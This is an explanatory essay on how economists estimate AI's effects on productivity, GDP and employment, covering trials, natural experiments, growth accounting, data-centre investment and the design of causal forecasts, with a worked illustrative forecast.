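Firms choose whether to adopt AI, but an experimenter can decide at random who gets it. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so neither interest rates nor remote work can explain a difference between them. Experiments are therefore the best evidence that AI itself changes how much people produce. But they measure the change for one task or one job, and economists need several more assumptions to estimate AI's effect on national growth.

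### Trials with workers and programmers

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem like one they might meet at work, and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. The assistant improved results at every level of education, but it helped less educated people most, which narrowed the gap in results. Everyone then did a further exercise without AI, and education still made a difference, so the assistant had not made people equally skilled.

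The gains can also vary for reasons unrelated to education. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but the gains went mainly to people who were good at questioning it and checking its answers. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who would benefit.

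Laboratory trials like these control conditions tightly but often lack realism, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out. Field trials follow people doing their actual jobs. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that in three field trials covering 4,867 software engineers, those given the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes accepted into a shared program).

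Not every field trial finds a gain. In 2025 the research organisation METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is poor evidence about AI's effect today, because the sample is small and the tools have improved greatly since, but it is better evidence that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, which probably removed from the sample the tasks where AI helped most.

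Even a perfect trial misses much of what matters to the economy, because the rest of the firm usually stays the same. Engineers who write code faster may still wait just as long for colleagues to review it. Similarly, giving a few workers in a steam-powered factory their own electric motors would have revealed little about the gains from rebuilding the factory around them.

A trial also holds demand fixed, so a 26% increase in pull requests doesn't show whether firms will need more programmers or fewer. If AI makes software cheaper, customers may order so much more that firms need more programmers, or order about the same amount, in which case firms need fewer.

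People outside the trial may also lose what the participants gain. If an AI tool improves some job applicants' cover letters but employers hold the same number of interviews as before, the tool only moves interviews from one applicant to another.

### Roll-outs, bans and outages

Natural experiments can cover more people and longer periods. One common kind compares workers who get a tool earlier with those at the same firm who get it later. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by much more among novices. This comparison works if the order of access didn't depend on which agents were about to improve anyway.

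A ban lets researchers measure what happens when people lose access to AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the activity of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the code-sharing site GitHub. In an early analysis of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used software to get around the block. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A ban is a weak test when many people evade it, and these results are too inconsistent to support a general estimate.

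Outages have the advantage that nobody chooses when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some of them relied on it. But an outage lasts only hours, so it shows how people cope when they suddenly lose a tool they have planned their day around. In a world without AI, they would have found other ways to work.

### Four shocks in Beijing

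*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate AI from three other shocks that hit the city at about the same time: tighter regulation of technology companies from 2021, the pandemic, and a property slump from 2022. It uses nearly five million job advertisements to score neighbourhoods by their AI exposure in 2018, then compares advertised wages in 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after ChatGPT's release.

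Wages in a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to other neighbourhoods. To adjust for the other shocks, He and colleagues used the 2018 share of advertisements in the industries each shock affected: information technology for regulation, catering and transport for the pandemic, and property and construction for the slump. With this adjustment, the estimated fall grew slightly, to 14%. They take this as a sign that the other shocks did not produce the result.

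However, these industry shares are crude measures of the shocks. The technology share can't distinguish a company that regulators pursued from one they ignored, and a noisy control removes only part of a confounder's influence. He and colleagues also rule out the three shocks because their estimated effects aren't statistically significant. But the estimate for property is −0.039 with a standard error of 0.109, so it is compatible with wages falling by more than 20%.

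The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation. The estimated fall was 17.5% in 2023 but only about 10% in 2024, when many more people were using AI. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the leading Chinese chatbots opened to the general public only in August 2023. Average wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had been falling since 2021. A second method, which predicted AI exposure from each neighbourhood's mix of industries, failed its check for parallel trends. The study is a good example of naming rival causes and trying to measure them, but it provides only weak evidence that AI reduced wages in Beijing.

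### Scaling up from tasks to the economy

To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, economists often multiply the share of output AI affects by the average cost saving. The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount of output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* made this method well known. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs. Tasks exposed to AI made up 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them within ten years, so AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of output. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour was 53.5% of their total cost, so the total saving would be 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives

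0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

In other words, tasks that account for $4.60 of every $100 of output become 14.4% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same $100 with 66 cents less labour and capital, and use what it saves to make something else.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a fuller model published by Anthropic, but its results are close to what a similar formula gives. The last three columns show their scenarios:

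| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
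| Points per year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The scenarios measure cost savings in logs, so 0.80 means that costs fall by 55%. Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's because their inputs are larger by factors of 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to about ten. Disagreements about several inputs can therefore produce a much larger disagreement about the result.

Experiments help estimate only one of the inputs. Acemoglu's 27% averaged the results of two early trials and roll-outs, including the one with customer-support agents. The 23% came from research on computer vision. Both figures reflect the technology of about 2023, before AI agents could complete long software tasks on their own, so the forecast now matters more to the history of the debate than to the current debate.

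Later forecasts have mostly been higher, but they vary. The bank BMO reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which would make output 1% higher by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per hour. They lowered this to 1.0–1.2 points in early 2026, after accounting for tasks the model failed. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

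The formula gives the size of a gain, but the annual growth rate depends on how long the economy takes to achieve it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues make this distinction and note that economies have historically been slow to integrate revolutionary technologies. A 3% gain adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth if it takes ten years and 0.6 if it takes five. After that, growth returns to its old rate unless AI keeps improving or speeds up research.

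The share of output affected can also change as AI improves. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and $50 of that is for a task AI can do. If AI makes the task 90% cheaper, the product's cost falls by $45, to $55. Another 90% cut in the task's cost saves only $4.50, or 8% of the new total, because the task is now a small part of it. A forecaster who kept the original share of one half would predict another fall of 45%. The basic formula can also underestimate the gains from AI, because it leaves out new products and, like Fogel's social saving, assumes that the rest of the economy is efficient.

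### How growth accounting divides the credit

Growth accounting works backwards from growth that has already happened. In its simplest form,

growth in output per hour = *s* × growth in capital per hour + growth in TFP

where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If *s* is 0.35, capital per hour grows by 2% and output per hour grows by 2%, capital accounts for 0.7 points and TFP for the other 1.3. Economists can measure output, capital and hours, but TFP is whatever is left over. It includes better technology and management, and also any errors in the other figures.

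Economists estimate one technology's contribution to growth by treating it as a separate kind of capital. Suppose computers earn 2% of national income and the amount of computing equipment per hour of work grows by 25% a year. Using computers then adds 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Economists also add the productivity gains of the industry that makes computers, weighted by the industry's size.

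The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to steam in 2004. James Watt had patented an improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimated that steam added no more than about 0.02 points a year to growth in British labour productivity before 1830. Engines were still rare, supplying about 165,000 horsepower in 1830 compared with about two million in 1870. Steam's contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after the patent. More than half of that came from railways. Counting only the engines in factories and mines would put the peak at little more than 0.1 points.

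Growth accounting also helped explain Solow's 1987 remark about computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 1994 that computers made up only about 2% of American business capital, so they could not yet have added much to growth. In 2000 Oliner and Sichel reported that growth in output per hour had risen from about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.6% in 1996–99. The use of information technology contributed about 0.5 percentage points of that growth in the first period and almost 1.0 in the second. This increase, together with faster productivity growth in making computers, accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

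The remaining third may also have depended on computers. Growth accounting assumes that a machine adds as much to output as its owner earns from it. A firm might pay $10,000 a year for AI software, spend a year retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures, and then see its output rise by $50,000 a year. Growth accounting would attribute about $10,000 of that increase to the software and the other $40,000 to TFP. An economist who treats retraining as an investment would move much of the $40,000 into a separate category. But if the firm would never have retrained anyone without AI, the counterfactual effect of AI is the full $50,000. AI's share of the same increase is therefore 20% under growth accounting and 100% under the counterfactual measure.

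Measured productivity may fall at first, because staff spend time on new procedures that statisticians don't count as output. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that national data often miss complementary investments like these, and that economists may credit AI's gains to capital when they belong to total factor productivity (TFP), or the reverse.

Growth accounting can also give a technology too much credit. If the firm would have spent its $10,000 on other equipment, that equipment would have added to output too.

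### What data centres add to GDP

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because spending on building data centres counts towards GDP. Estimates of this effect for 2025 vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of the year, according to Gizmodo. Economists at the St Louis Fed attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth over the whole year.

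Imports explain much of the disagreement over AI's share of economic growth. When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100,000 to investment and subtract $100,000 for imports, so GDP doesn't change. An economist who looks only at investment will overstate AI's contribution to GDP by $100,000.

Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, shows that AI's estimated share of growth depends on which investment is counted. Investment in all information-processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Leaving out categories such as medical instruments and photocopiers reduced this to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduced it to 36%. Soto and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter is similar. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026)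 reports it as 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of annualised growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so both estimates include ordinary office computers and software.

In the third quarter, the U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, revised up from 3.4% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). By that measure, AI investment added roughly nothing to growth. In the same month, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added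 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*.

Data from a single quarter can be misleading, however. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due in December. If companies bought equipment early and stored it, statisticians would count it as inventories. Subtracting those imports from investment without also counting the inventories would understate AI's contribution. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) reports that inventories rose and were the main reason growth was faster than in the second quarter.

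None of these accounting exercises shows what would have happened without the boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. In the model, the rest raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The effect is limited partly because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to extra demand, which reduces spending on things like housing.

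Furman's 0.3% is the total effect since mid-2024. If annual growth is 2%, Knightley's 36% comes to about 0.7 percentage points in a single year. The estimates differ partly because Knightley includes software and counts all the growth in technology investment, even growth that would have happened anyway. Furman's figure is the better estimate of how different the economy is because of data centres, though it depends on one model and leaves out any output gained by using the equipment.

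The rise in share prices may have added as much to GDP as the building. Furman estimates that the two together raised GDP by 0.6%. Knightley calculates that households have gained $33 trillion in financial wealth since ChatGPT's release and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which comes to 0.44% of GDP. But this calculation attributes the entire gain to AI. Furman notes that seven companies heavily involved in AI produced about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies. If AI caused only that fraction of the gain in wealth, Knightley's figure would fall to under 0.2% of GDP.

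### What using AI has added to output

American output per hour grew by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026 (Fleming, *Q1 2026*) and by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Both figures are well above the average for the 2010s. The question is how much of the improvement came from people using AI.

If AI were responsible for recent productivity gains, those gains should have been largest in the industries that use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found some support for this. In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. But AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries had increased their contribution to national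 productivity growth since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturers reported using AI less.

Industries that use a lot of AI may also have been growing faster all along. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low AI exposure and found that each group's productivity trend had been fairly consistent, which suggests that much of the gap between industries is older than generative AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

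Estimates for the whole economy are mostly small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman is slightly more positive. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, as 冯 reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). If all of that came after ChatGPT's release, the gain is 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. That is more than Acemoglu's forecast, but a small fraction of what Anthropic's researchers think existing models could add.

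Some economists see a larger effect in particular industries. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell, and inferred that AI was contributing a great deal (Fortune, 2026). Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship with productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Goldman's two findings are compatible, because large gains in a few uses can have too small an effect on a national average to detect.

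The two main measures of productivity also give different results. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates a 57% chance, based on output per hour, that the US had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025. The estimate is only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). One explanation is that workers have more equipment and software but the economy isn't yet using its resources much more efficiently.

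A similar gap between the measures opened in the mid-1990s, shortly before the benefits of computers became obvious, so weak TFP figures don't rule out a coming boom. The comparison gives little idea how likely one is, because the 1990s are a case in which the boom arrived.

### Other reasons productivity may have risen

Weak hiring is one commonly cited explanation for strong productivity growth. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* argues that productivity looks strong because output kept growing while employment barely did, and that AI investment adds to output without needing much labour. The first point only restates what productivity means and doesn't explain how firms produced more without hiring. The second can explain only a little if most of the equipment is imported.

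If fewer beginners were employed, average productivity could rise even if nobody became more productive. Suppose the missing beginners would have made up 1% of total employment and each would have produced half as much as other workers. Average output per worker would then be about 0.5% higher without them, which is as large as Furman's estimate of AI's total contribution. The increase would be an effect of AI only if AI had kept those beginners out of work.

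Firms that hired too many people during the pandemic could also expand for a while without recruiting, or cut staff without losing output. This would raise productivity most in technology companies, which hired heavily and also use the most AI. Brown thinks over-hiring explains the earlier job cuts in those industries but not the later ones.

Firms can also raise output per hour by running their staff and machines harder. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for this. That measure grew by only 0.2% over 2025, while headline output per hour grew much faster. Official TFP, which isn't adjusted this way, grew by 0.8% that year, only slightly above its 2007–2019 average of 0.6%, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running*.

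Changes that began in 2020 could also have raised measured productivity growth. Americans started unusually many new businesses, workers moved between industries, and many people began working from home, where they may put in hours that surveys don't record. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year from AI would be very hard to distinguish from the effects of these changes, since productivity growth often changes by a point from year to year. An effect of 1 point a year would be much easier to detect if it lasted several years, but economists would still have to show that AI caused it.

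## Writing forecasts that separate AI from other causes

Economists find it hard to measure what AI has already done to jobs and productivity, and forecasting what it will do is harder. Most published forecasts avoid the problem by predicting an outcome without separating out AI's effect. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), for example, 32 forecasters expected the American economy to grow by 2.1–2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. Those figures include the effects they expect from AI, tariffs, immigration and everything else.

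An outcome forecast can be right even if the forecaster is wrong about AI's effect. Suppose two people both expect American unemployment of 5% in 2030. One thinks it would be 4% without AI, and the other thinks it would still be 5%. Their forecasts will be equally accurate, although the first person expects AI to have increased unemployment by about 1.7 million people and the second expects no net effect.

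Revisions to an outcome forecast can also have more than one cause. Kishor reports in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that professional forecasters' median estimate of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The increase could reflect the expected effect of AI, but productivity had grown quickly in the meantime, so a forecaster who ignored AI and extrapolated from recent data would also have raised the estimate.

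### Why conditional forecasts can mislead

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome on the assumption that something else happens. For example, a forecaster might expect one unemployment rate if AI progress is fast and another if it is slow. The difference between the two rates is not necessarily AI's effect, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Unemployment in 2030 | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
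|---|---|---|
| No investment boom | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Investment boom | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Fast progress adds one percentage point to unemployment whether or not there is a boom. Suppose a boom has a 50% chance of happening. It also makes fast progress likelier, because AI companies can buy more chips: the chance of fast progress is 80% in a boom and 20% otherwise. If progress turns out to be fast, there is then an 80% chance that there was a boom, so the conditional forecast is

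0.8 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 5.3%.

If progress is slow, the conditional forecast is 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 5.2%. Both forecasts are correct, but they differ by only 0.1 points even though AI's effect is 1 point, because the boom masks the other 0.9 points.

A single event could easily affect both AI progress and the economy. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed on 30 November 2026 thought a collapse in AI-related spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. Such a collapse would also leave AI companies with less computing power. Slow AI progress and high unemployment might then occur together without the slow progress causing the unemployment.

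The usual remedy is to compare fast and slow progress within each row of the table, which gives the correct answer of 1 point. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes causal forecasts as combinations of conditional ones in this sense. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Nobody has yet studied how well this works. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

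The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. The test would show whether a forecaster can tell a cause from a correlation, but not whether they would choose the right variables for a real economy.

Comparing within rows also assumes that the boom comes first. If fast progress causes the boom, because investors rush to build data centres, the boom is a mediator and the jobs it creates are part of AI's effect. The total effect is then the difference between the two conditional forecasts, 0.1 points. The same table and probabilities therefore support an effect of either 1 point or 0.1 points, depending on which event causes the other. In practice, each probably contributes to the other. A forecaster can reduce the problem by conditioning on investment in 2026 when forecasting the effect of progress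 from 2027 onwards.

Conditional betting markets have the same weaknesses as observational studies, as dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of two markets, one on Tesla's share price if the company fires Elon Musk and one on the price if it keeps him. The board might fire him only if the company were already in trouble, which would lower the price in the first market even if firing him helped. If the board decided by tossing a coin, the difference in prices would measure the effect of firing him, but no one can randomize the pace of AI progress in this way.

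### What recent surveys ask

The most detailed recent survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast each outcome four times: once with no assumption about AI, and once each "assuming" slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts were:

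| | No assumption | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, start of 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, start of 2030 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

This wording does not isolate the effect of AI. Respondents who assume rapid progress may reasonably also assume an investment boom, as in the invented example. Even in the slow scenario, AI can resolve most customer complaints and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The difference between the rapid and slow scenarios therefore leaves out the effect of everything AI does in the slow one.

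Subtracting one median forecast from another can also produce a difference that most of the forecasters don't expect. Suppose three economists forecast unemployment of 4%, 5% and 6% under slow AI progress, and 6%, 5% and 6% respectively under rapid progress. The median rises from 5% to 6%, although two of the three expect no difference.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in their rapid scenario, based on the difference between forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. Applied to about 270 million people, that gap of 4.2 percentage points comes to 11 million, which they round down. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two worlds probably differ in other ways and that the gap is not a clean causal effect, but in the abstract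 they call the losses attributable to AI without that caveat. The figure also depends on how they weighted the economists' responses. Before they adjusted for experience and region, the forecast under rapid progress was 58%.

The same survey's questions about policies are better designed. Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The economists' median estimate was that a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by 0.5 percentage points in 2030. A similar instruction could improve the questions about AI by telling respondents to assume that an unexpected discovery makes progress rapid, and that investment and interest rates until the discovery were the same as they would otherwise have been.

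Karger and colleagues also conclude that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 15% of the total variance in forecasts of 2030 unemployment, disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. However, two economists can disagree within a scenario for reasons unrelated to AI. If one expects 5% unemployment under rapid progress and the other 7%, they may both think AI adds one percentage point but disagree about whether there will be a recession.

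The scenario probabilities may already be out of date. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by September. The conditional forecasts should stay valid longer, since they don't depend on how likely each scenario is.

Other surveys ask about either causes or measurable outcomes. The Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked the causal question of whether AI adoption "will lead to a substantial increase" in unemployment in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. But its *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" only as large enough to matter, so one economist who agrees might have in mind a rise of half a percentage point and another a rise of five. In June 2026, its *Survey 21* (2026)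 asked for the unemployment rate in December 2026, which anyone can check but which doesn't isolate AI's effect. A good question would combine the causal wording with a number and a date.

### What the forecaster should state

A forecast of AI's effect needs a comparison with what would happen without AI, and "without AI" needs a definition. It could mean that nobody built generative AI, or that AI stays as capable and as widely used as it is today. The second definition is more useful for most decisions, because they can't undo the AI development and adoption of the last four years.

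The forecaster should also name the main rival causes and forecast each one and its effect. For example, a forecaster might predict that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates to 3% by 2028 and that this will raise junior hiring by 2%. If rates are still 5% in 2028, readers can correct the forecast of hiring without AI before they judge the estimate of AI's effect. They couldn't make that correction if the forecaster had said only that interest rates may matter too.

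When AI's effect depends on another cause, a forecast needs a separate estimate for each way that cause could develop. For example, if AI eliminates more junior jobs where people work remotely, the forecaster should estimate the jobs lost to AI if remote work continues and if people return to the office, and give a probability for each scenario.

The forecast needs a date because an effect may take years to appear, and may later disappear if the jobs were going to end anyway. No observation could disprove a claim that AI will "eventually" replace beginners. The forecaster should also list observations that would count against the estimate because they are much more likely if AI matters little than if it matters a lot. Youth unemployment is a poor test of an AI effect, since a recession would also raise it.

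### How to settle a causal question

The simplest way to settle a forecast is with an official indicator, which is how Karger and colleagues plan to settle most of their questions. Everyone can agree on the published unemployment rate, but it doesn't show whether AI caused it to change. An indicator closer to AI's effect, such as the employment gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI, may still have other explanations, including remote work.

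Forecasters can instead predict what a named future study will find. Karger and colleagues do this for the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. A later round of a St Louis Fed study will settle the question. If nobody runs one, the institute will appoint experts to choose a substitute. That question is about use, but forecasters could predict an estimated effect of AI in the same way.

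Forecasters who predict a study's result would also be predicting its errors. The Stanford payroll team's within-firm estimate for the most exposed young workers fell from about 11% to about 5% between versions, so who was right could depend on which version was used. Specifying the data and method in advance helps, as does naming studies by two teams that disagree.

A panel of judges can weigh all the evidence, including problems nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions. A panel of economic historians would probably have ruled in 1955 that railways were indispensable to American growth, and many of its members might have ruled the other way after reading Fogel. Karger and colleagues used an imagined panel for their question about AI progress. They told respondents how 361 experts had expected the panel to vote, which may have drawn the answers closer together.

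Organisers can make a panel more reliable by choosing judges from rival camps before the outcome is known and asking each for a range. If the ranges barely overlap, the organisers should leave the question unresolved, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

### Using a historical analogy

Economists in the survey often cited electrification, cars and personal computers to explain why even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly by 2030. Such analogies are only as reliable as the estimates of the earlier technology's effect, and for railways those estimates differ about ninefold.

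Forecasters should name the estimate they are using and check which factors it allows to change. The highest estimate of the railways' effect, 27% of output, allows the national population to shrink by two-thirds without railways. With the population fixed, the same model gives 5.5%. AI is unlikely to change the population by nearly as much as two-thirds, so 5.5% is the better starting point for a forecast of AI's effect on output.

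A forecast of AI's effects also depends on which complementary technologies and work practices already exist. Electrification took about 40 years to show up in national productivity, partly because many factories did not yet have cheap power. Offices already have computers and internet connections, so one of the main causes of the earlier delay is absent. Firms still have to reorganise their work around AI, which is a reason to expect some delay, but not to assume it will also last 40 years.

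### A worked forecast of entry-level employment

All the numbers in this forecast are illustrative. The forecast is for employment in December 2029 among Americans aged 22–25 in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations, as measured in the ADP payroll records. Their employment in December 2026 is set to 100. "Further AI" means any increase in AI's abilities or use after December 2026.

| | Central estimate | 80% range |
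|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth in these occupations | +3 | 0 to +6 |
| Cheaper borrowing revives hiring | +2 | −2 to +6 |
| Recession (25% chance, would cost 8) | −2 | −8 to 0 |
| Whole teams return to the office (20% chance, would add 4) | +1 | 0 to +4 |
| Employment without further AI | 104 | 96 to 110 |
| Effect of further AI | −7 | −17 to +2 |
| Employment with further AI | 97 | 84 to 108 |

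The −7 accounts for the interaction between AI and remote work. Further AI subtracts 8 points if remote work stays at today's level but only 4 if whole teams return to the office, which averages about 7 at the stated odds. The range extends above zero because cheaper software or advice might increase demand enough to create junior jobs.

Employment in this group fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, and the same pace from December 2026 would take it to about 91. The forecast is higher because it assumes that interest rates caused part of the earlier fall and that their effect will fade. A forecaster who thinks interest rates had little effect should change that row and explain why.

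The combined ranges assume that the causes vary independently, which isn't quite right. A collapse in AI spending could both cause a recession and slow AI progress, so the jobs lost to the recession would partly offset the jobs saved by slower AI progress. The forecast counts those losses in the recession row because they would come from weak demand, not from AI doing the work.

The forecaster starts with a 60% chance that further AI will cost at least 5 points, and plans to check in June 2028 whether junior hiring has fallen more at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms that don't. If AI's effect is that large, there is perhaps a 15% chance that researchers will find no difference. If it is smaller, the chance is 60%. Finding no difference should therefore lower the 60% to

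(0.6 × 0.15) / (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 27%.

Steady junior hiring in highly exposed jobs that people do in person would also count against a large effect. So would a gap that stops widening among 22- to 25-year-olds while a smaller one opens among people in their late twenties.

The forecaster will check the 97 against payroll records. For the −7, the forecaster names the Stanford team and Lambert and Schindler, and asks them for estimates by the end of 2030 that apply both teams' definitions of a junior worker to the same data. If the teams don't produce these estimates, five judges chosen in advance will each give a range.

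The forecasts of employment and of AI's effect on it need separate tests because employment could reach 97 even if further AI had no effect. If ordinary growth adds 3 points, cheaper borrowing adds 2 and a recession subtracts 8, the employment forecast will be exactly right, but the forecast of AI's effect will be wrong by 7 points.
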